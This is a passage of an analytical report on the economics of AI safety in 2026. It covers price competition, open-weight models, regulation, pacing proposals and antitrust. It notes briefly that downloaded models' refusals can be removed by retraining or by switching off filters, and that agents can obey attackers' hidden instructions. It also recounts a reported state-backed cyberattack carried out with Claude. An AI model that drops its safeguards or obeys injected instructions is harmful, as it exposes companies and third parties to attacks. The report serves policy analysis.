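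The three American leaders also sell cheaper models, which weakens the link between price and safety practices. On Vercel's gateway, OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost about a sixth of the average price per token in July, and it accounted for 85% of the volume OpenAI added that month. OpenAI's customers can therefore save money without leaving a developer with a C+ safety grade. Anthropic's cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost about two thirds of the gateway's average, so its customers had to go elsewhere for anything much cheaper, such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which cost a sixteenth of the average.

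### What happens to safeguards after download

As Amodei argues, an open-weight developer can hardly enforce its safeguards after release. Anyone with the parameters can train the model further so that it stops refusing requests, often at little cost, or switch off any separate filter. Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the change.

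This accidental route is relevant to the businesses that have moved. AT&T tunes open models on its own data and says the results equal or beat closed models at particular tasks, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same Financial Times story. If an AT&T model has lost some of its refusals, that is probably harmless while it sorts network faults, but it matters more once the same model answers the public.

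Much of a developer's protection can come from systems outside the model. In a 2025 journal article, DeepSeek rated the safety of its R1 model as moderate by itself and much better with the risk-control system DeepSeek runs in its service. People who download R1 don't get that system.

Companies that host open models can add the missing safeguards by screening requests, banning accounts and keeping logs, much as closed developers do. Free classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard make this fairly easy. But hosts may not do it, because they compete on price with every other host of the same model, and a classifier adds proportionally more to the cost of serving a cheap model than an expensive one.

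Hosts also face the customer pressure over data retention that made Anthropic back down. Plushcap's *Vercel Blog* lists a November post announcing an audited zero-retention service for Vercel's gateway.

Researchers have made some progress on safeguards that still work after users download a model. In 2025 a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute removed material on biological threats from a model's training data. The filtered model resisted extensive retraining on such material far better than a model trained only to refuse dangerous requests, but it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied.

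### Which work moves

Most of the work that has moved looks routine. Vinay Kuruvila, Tinder's chief technology officer, told the Financial Times that the company's annualized AI spending had risen from $1 million in January to $10 million in July, so it began sending some users' requests to open models. He thinks the leading closed models are already good enough for 90% of what Tinder needs, so he may not need closed models if open ones catch up.

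AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day. That would cost about $330 million a year at $20 per million tokens, the price Tunguz gives for Fable 5, and about $8 million a year at 50 cents per million. AT&T would never send all of that text to the most expensive model on sale, but safety arguments are unlikely to persuade a buyer to pay 40 times as much for work a cheap model does well.

Anthropic kept the demanding work for most of 2026. In May it took 70% to 80% of the gateway's spending on what Vercel calls high-stakes uses, namely building applications, back-office agents and coding agents. In July DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the text in coding, but Anthropic still received over 80% of the spending. Vercel attributes this to buyers first sorting their tasks by difficulty, then choosing on price among the models that can do them.

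That protection is weakening. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, open models built for agents that work through long tasks, accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open models' share of spending in July. Vercel calls them the first to take a meaningful part of the work that used to go to closed developers. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, so customers were not just choosing the cheapest models available.

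A careless developer can also do more damage in this kind of work. Unlike a chatbot that drafts product descriptions, an agent with access to a company's files and systems can delete or leak them, or obey an attacker's hidden instructions. CAISI found DeepSeek's models especially prone to obeying such instructions. The move of personal assistants from Google to DeepSeek raises a different concern. The stakes of each conversation are usually low, but some users are children or people in distress, and how the model responds to them depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

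### Whether dangerous users follow prices

Very little of this usage comes from people who want to build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, and those people have different priorities from Tinder's. Suppose an attacker needs 50 million tokens to plan and carry out an intrusion. That costs $1,000 at Fable 5's price and $25 at the average OpenRouter price. A criminal who expects a $100,000 ransom will care less about saving $975 than about finding a model that is capable enough, doesn't refuse, and doesn't report him.

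The best-known case fits this. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with Claude doing most of the work. Cheaper Chinese models were available, and the group still chose an expensive American one. Anthropic found the campaign because it monitors how customers use Claude. Had the attackers used a downloaded model, no developer would have been in a position to notice. (Anthropic gains from both halves of that story, the power of its model and the value of its monitoring, and some outside researchers thought it had published too little evidence.)

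Some misuse does depend on price. A fraudster who sends personalized messages to millions of people might need 10 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at the higher price and $5,000 at the lower one. The lower price makes some fraud profitable that otherwise would not be. So falling prices probably matter more for mass fraud and spam than for the rare, severe harms that dominate debates about frontier AI.

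Severe harms depend mainly on whether a capable model with removable safeguards exists, and hardly at all on its market share. Suppose 100 people are trying to misuse AI. Ninety already look for whichever model refuses least, and ten use whatever ordinary customers use. If half of ordinary customers switch to a weakly protected model, five of those ten switch too, and the number facing weak safeguards rises from 90 to 95. If attackers were less well informed and only 20 looked for the model that refuses least, the same switch would raise the number from 20 to 60. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the case for worrying about ordinary customers' choices depends largely on how many malicious users are lazy or uninformed.

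Market share could still matter indirectly. Paying customers give Moonshot and Z.ai money to train stronger models, which they may then release for anyone to download. This effect is slower than the one the squeeze view usually describes, and it would continue even if no dangerous user ever switched models.

### Whether buyers pay more for safety

Falling prices would do less harm if enough customers preferred careful developers and paid extra for them. Anthropic is the obvious example. In July, its tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers on Vercel's gateway, yet it received 65% of spending there, even though customers can switch models by changing one line of code.

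Buyers want more than a low price. Researchers whose work MIT Sloan describes estimated that OpenRouter's users could cut their costs by more than 70% by replacing the closed models they used with open ones that scored better on benchmarks, but the users hadn't switched. Safety might be one reason, along with habit, trust in a familiar supplier, integration work, and doubts about whether benchmarks predict performance on a company's own tasks.

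The rest of the evidence points to capability. Vercel attributes Anthropic's premium to the difference between what cheap models can do and what customers need done. When Anthropic released Opus 5 at about half the price of Fable 5, nine in ten teams using Fable 5 reduced their use of it within a month, most often moving to Opus 5. The teams that moved to Opus 5 stayed with the same developer, so its safety practices can't explain the move.

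In September OpenAI and Anthropic released top models at the same price within two days of each other. Over its first 12 days on the gateway, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 7.7% of all spending, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took 3.7%. OpenAI had just rated Astra "Critical" for cyber danger, which evidently didn't deter customers and may have attracted some. Anthropic's unpopular 30-day data-retention rule, which it had only begun to relax that month, complicates the comparison.

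The strongest evidence against a safety premium is how quickly Anthropic's share fell in the autumn. Its safety practices did not get worse between August and October, and by most accounts it was tightening them. If customers had been paying for those practices, they would have had no new reason to leave. Better or cheaper rivals explain the drop more simply.

Buyers will pay for protection when they would bear the loss. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built its own chat tool on open models and never lets customers' data into closed ones, Infostart reports. Open models were the safer choice for the company because by safety it meant keeping data under its own control. A company might also pay more for an agent that resists hidden instructions, since its own files are at stake. Tsoy's model predicts this willingness to pay, which doesn't extend to preventing harm to third parties.

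The surcharge needed to cover safety work is small, however. At the $1.7 billion a year estimated earlier, Anthropic's safety work would cost about 2.5% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Customers who already pay several times the going price would hardly notice a surcharge of that size, even if only a minority of them cared what it was for. The surcharge gets harder to charge as rivals' models catch up, and open-weight sellers don't have to charge it. Some laws also exempt those sellers from some safety requirements.

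## Safety rules and agreements that bind all competitors

A developer can rarely pass the cost of safety work on to customers who can buy a similar model from a rival that skipped that work. A law that put the same cost on every seller would remove much of that problem if it were enforced.

### Two sellers

Suppose two developers sell identical models. Customers buy 100 units in total from whichever is cheaper, and split their purchases evenly if the prices match. Each unit costs $4 to serve. Competition has pushed the price down to $5, and each seller needs the remaining $1 for research and salaries. A safety measure would add $1 to the cost of each unit.

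| Case | A's cost | B's cost | Price | A's gross profit | B's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pays for safety | $4 | $4 | Both $5 | $50 | $50 |
| Only A pays, and keeps its price | $5 | $4 | Both $5 | $0 | $50 |
| Only A pays, and raises its price | $5 | $4 | A $6, B $5 | $0 | $100 |
| Both pay | $5 | $5 | Both $6 | $50 | $50 |

If only A pays, it loses all its gross profit whatever price it sets. If both pay, customers cover the cost and each seller earns as much as before, although its gross margin falls from 20% to 17%. But customers may buy less at the higher price. If they bought a tenth less, each seller would earn $45.

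A seller could still cheat by secretly skipping the measure, which would save it $50 and double its gross profit. If an inspector catches one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed $500, ten times the seller's gross profit, to make cheating unprofitable. A company with thin margins might be unable to pay that much, so the fine would deter it less. If each seller earned $250 instead, cheating would add only 20% to its profit. Margins therefore still matter when a rule binds everyone, but much less if inspections are frequent.

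### How close present rules come

The main rules cover developers based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, the developer's revenue, or both.

| Rule | Developers covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, with the strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Test for and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
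| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with the same two thresholds | Publish a safety plan, report incidents |
| Illinois audit law | Large developers, above a revenue threshold | Independent audits |
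| White House accord, September 2026 | Six American companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee |

The EU's law is the closest to the two-seller example. It applies to foreign developers and has no revenue threshold for these duties. Open-weight developers can skip some of the paperwork, except for models in the strictest category. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's October run rate, 3% is about $2.4 billion, more than the $1.7 billion estimated earlier for a year of its safety work. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than seven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the same rate.

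California lets each developer write its own safety framework and then holds the developer to it, so a careless developer can comply cheaply by promising little. An audit has the same limit if it checks only whether the developer kept its promises. Such laws make it harder to lie about safety, but they don't require the same level of safety from every developer.

The thresholds also leave out some of the low-cost rivals that worry people. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. European regulators can still put a smaller model in the strict category if they judge it capable enough. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a laboratory owned by Alibaba would meet its revenue threshold, but an independent laboratory that gives its best model away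 might not.

The White House accord is weaker than any of these laws because no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A signatory that spent less on controls than the others would keep the savings, as seller B does in the example.

### Plans of the new Congress

The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the leading bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, in July, before the election. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says it would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments.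 The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". If the government was willing to use this power, no company could gain by ignoring a suspension order while its rivals obeyed.

The bill has the same gap as the state laws because it covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It originally barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but on November 19 Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that her version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

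Other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it. Representative Ted Lieu would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Two more bills would make developers and operators liable when AI agents hack someone. Unlike the thresholds, liability can reach a small developer that causes harm, but only if the victim can trace the attack and the developer has money to pay.

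Any of these bills would probably need President Trump's signature, because the Democratic majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. His administration has mostly fought such rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In February the White House called a Utah bill by a Republican lawmaker, Doug Fiefia, "unfixable", and it did not pass the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). State laws may therefore be the only binding American rules for some time.

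### Developers no regulator reaches

If the example also had a third seller that no regulator reaches, with a serving cost of $4 and a price of $5, the two regulated sellers would again have to choose between losing their customers and earning nothing. A rule that covers most of the market can thus push customers towards the part it doesn't cover.

Regulators can still impose rules on the companies that host an unregulated developer's model and the businesses that build on it. They could require a host in California or Germany to screen requests and report attacks whichever model it runs. Both sides of the price war would then bear that cost. The rule would protect ordinary customers but would not cover a criminal running a downloaded copy on his own machines.

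Licences don't solve that problem either. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. They also note that when one company judges a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish it with little testing. They propose opening models in stages, as evidence of safety accumulates. Governments where the developers are based would have to agree to this, and in mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues found that China's rules on generative AI dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

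The United States has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to chips, which may delay a dangerous open model but doesn't make its developer more careful. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued a rule targeting a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and lawmakers want to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, Lau and colleagues report. The same administration had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then.

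### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, also called *Pacing the Frontier*. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) saved a copy of the list of signatories on July 28, when it had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Fudenberg and Koh put the later total above 1,300 and describe the letter as a request for the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow down. In early September OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

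Dario Amodei's essay followed on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He thought that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His plan had three steps:

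- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian ones.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of the middle step. If a model can break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed alignment tests before going further. Developers could also limit how much computing they use for training, or how far they let AI systems improve other AI systems.

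Anthropic adopted the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This step is the easiest to take alone, and it also makes the others more feasible. A developer that agrees to slow down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes cheating more attractive. Evaluators inside each company could reveal that progress if they were allowed to report it to the other companies or a government.

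Elon Musk supported the call but said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not prevent accidents while a developer is testing a model, such as the attack on Hugging Face. It would also widen the gap between what developers have and what outsiders can see.

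The agreement did not include China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes China Daily's objection that a global framework without China "is not quite global". Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead while it slows down, partly by restricting China's access to chips, which gives China little reason to join.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

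Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or simply limiting output, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown by AI developers as a limit on output, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal.

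Courts are suspicious of such agreements because competitors can profit from them at their customers' expense, and AI developers could do the same. In the earlier payback example, a $4 billion training run lost $1 billion because a rival caught up within four months. If two developers in that position agreed to skip their next runs, each would be $1 billion better off, even if neither cared about safety, but their customers would wait longer for a better model.

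In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument much like the squeeze view. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, on the grounds that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court ruled that competitors can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. A judge might well apply the same reasoning to an agreement among AI companies, even though it would restrict speed rather than prices.

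Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that the government might need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to the companies arranging it themselves.

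Public support for an idea isn't a binding agreement. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 four days after the suit, so the subscribers may struggle to show that they lost anything. The suit could still discourage the detailed talks that a real agreement would need. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further than the plaintiffs and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

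Developers have legally safer options. Holland & Knight says a court would look very differently at companies that jointly invest in safety research but set their own timelines, and an existing law on research ventures partly protects such projects. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, joint research could matter a lot. In the earlier example, the danger of 0.9 lay between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing were stable. If joint research raised the speed of safety knowledge from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs would fall to 0.4 and 0.8. The danger would then be above both cutoffs, so racing forever would no longer be stable, even if the companies had agreed on no limit.

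A law that sets the limit directly also avoids the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) covers proposed principles for legislation and steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

The American Conservative's opinion piece *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would be "difficult for anyone but deep-pocketed and established players to meet". The objection has some economic merit because many compliance costs are fixed. The magazine says Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, the annual cost of $200 million is about 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate. The same cost would be 40% of revenue for a developer with $500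 million in revenue.

Rules can also delay newcomers. David Sacks warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the American offices that issue driving licences, would make models wait for approval and handicap the United States against China (Fortune, 2026). When Amodei proposed mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse him of locking in Anthropic's dominance.

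Lawmakers can exempt small companies from safety rules, as the revenue thresholds in California and New York do. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, notes that Amodei repeatedly asks for lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier. But exempt companies might undercut careful developers, so lawmakers have to balance that risk against the burden of rules on small companies. Thresholds based on what a model can do would handle this better than revenue thresholds, and governments could pay to test small developers' models. A startup that uses someone else's model would have little to do under either kind of threshold.

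Differences between state laws are a separate burden. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that they cost smaller businesses most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). His group's members would gain from a weak national rule, but a strong one would also remove the inconsistency he objects to.

At the frontier, compliance costs are small compared with training costs. In the earlier example, a market with $60 billion in yearly gross profit supported six developers, each spending $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Adding $200 million a year in compliance costs for each developer would hardly change that number. Reducing it to five would take about $2 billion each.

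Limits on speed could do more to rebuild rents if they bound everyone, because the leaders would keep their lead and no newcomer could overtake them. If closed developers with a four-month lead slowed down for two months while open-weight developers carried on, the lead would shrink to two months and prices would come under more pressure. Amodei's plan combines a slowdown for the leaders with measures against followers, including stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Those measures would help Anthropic keep its prices up even if the slowdown never happened, so lawmakers have reason to judge them separately.
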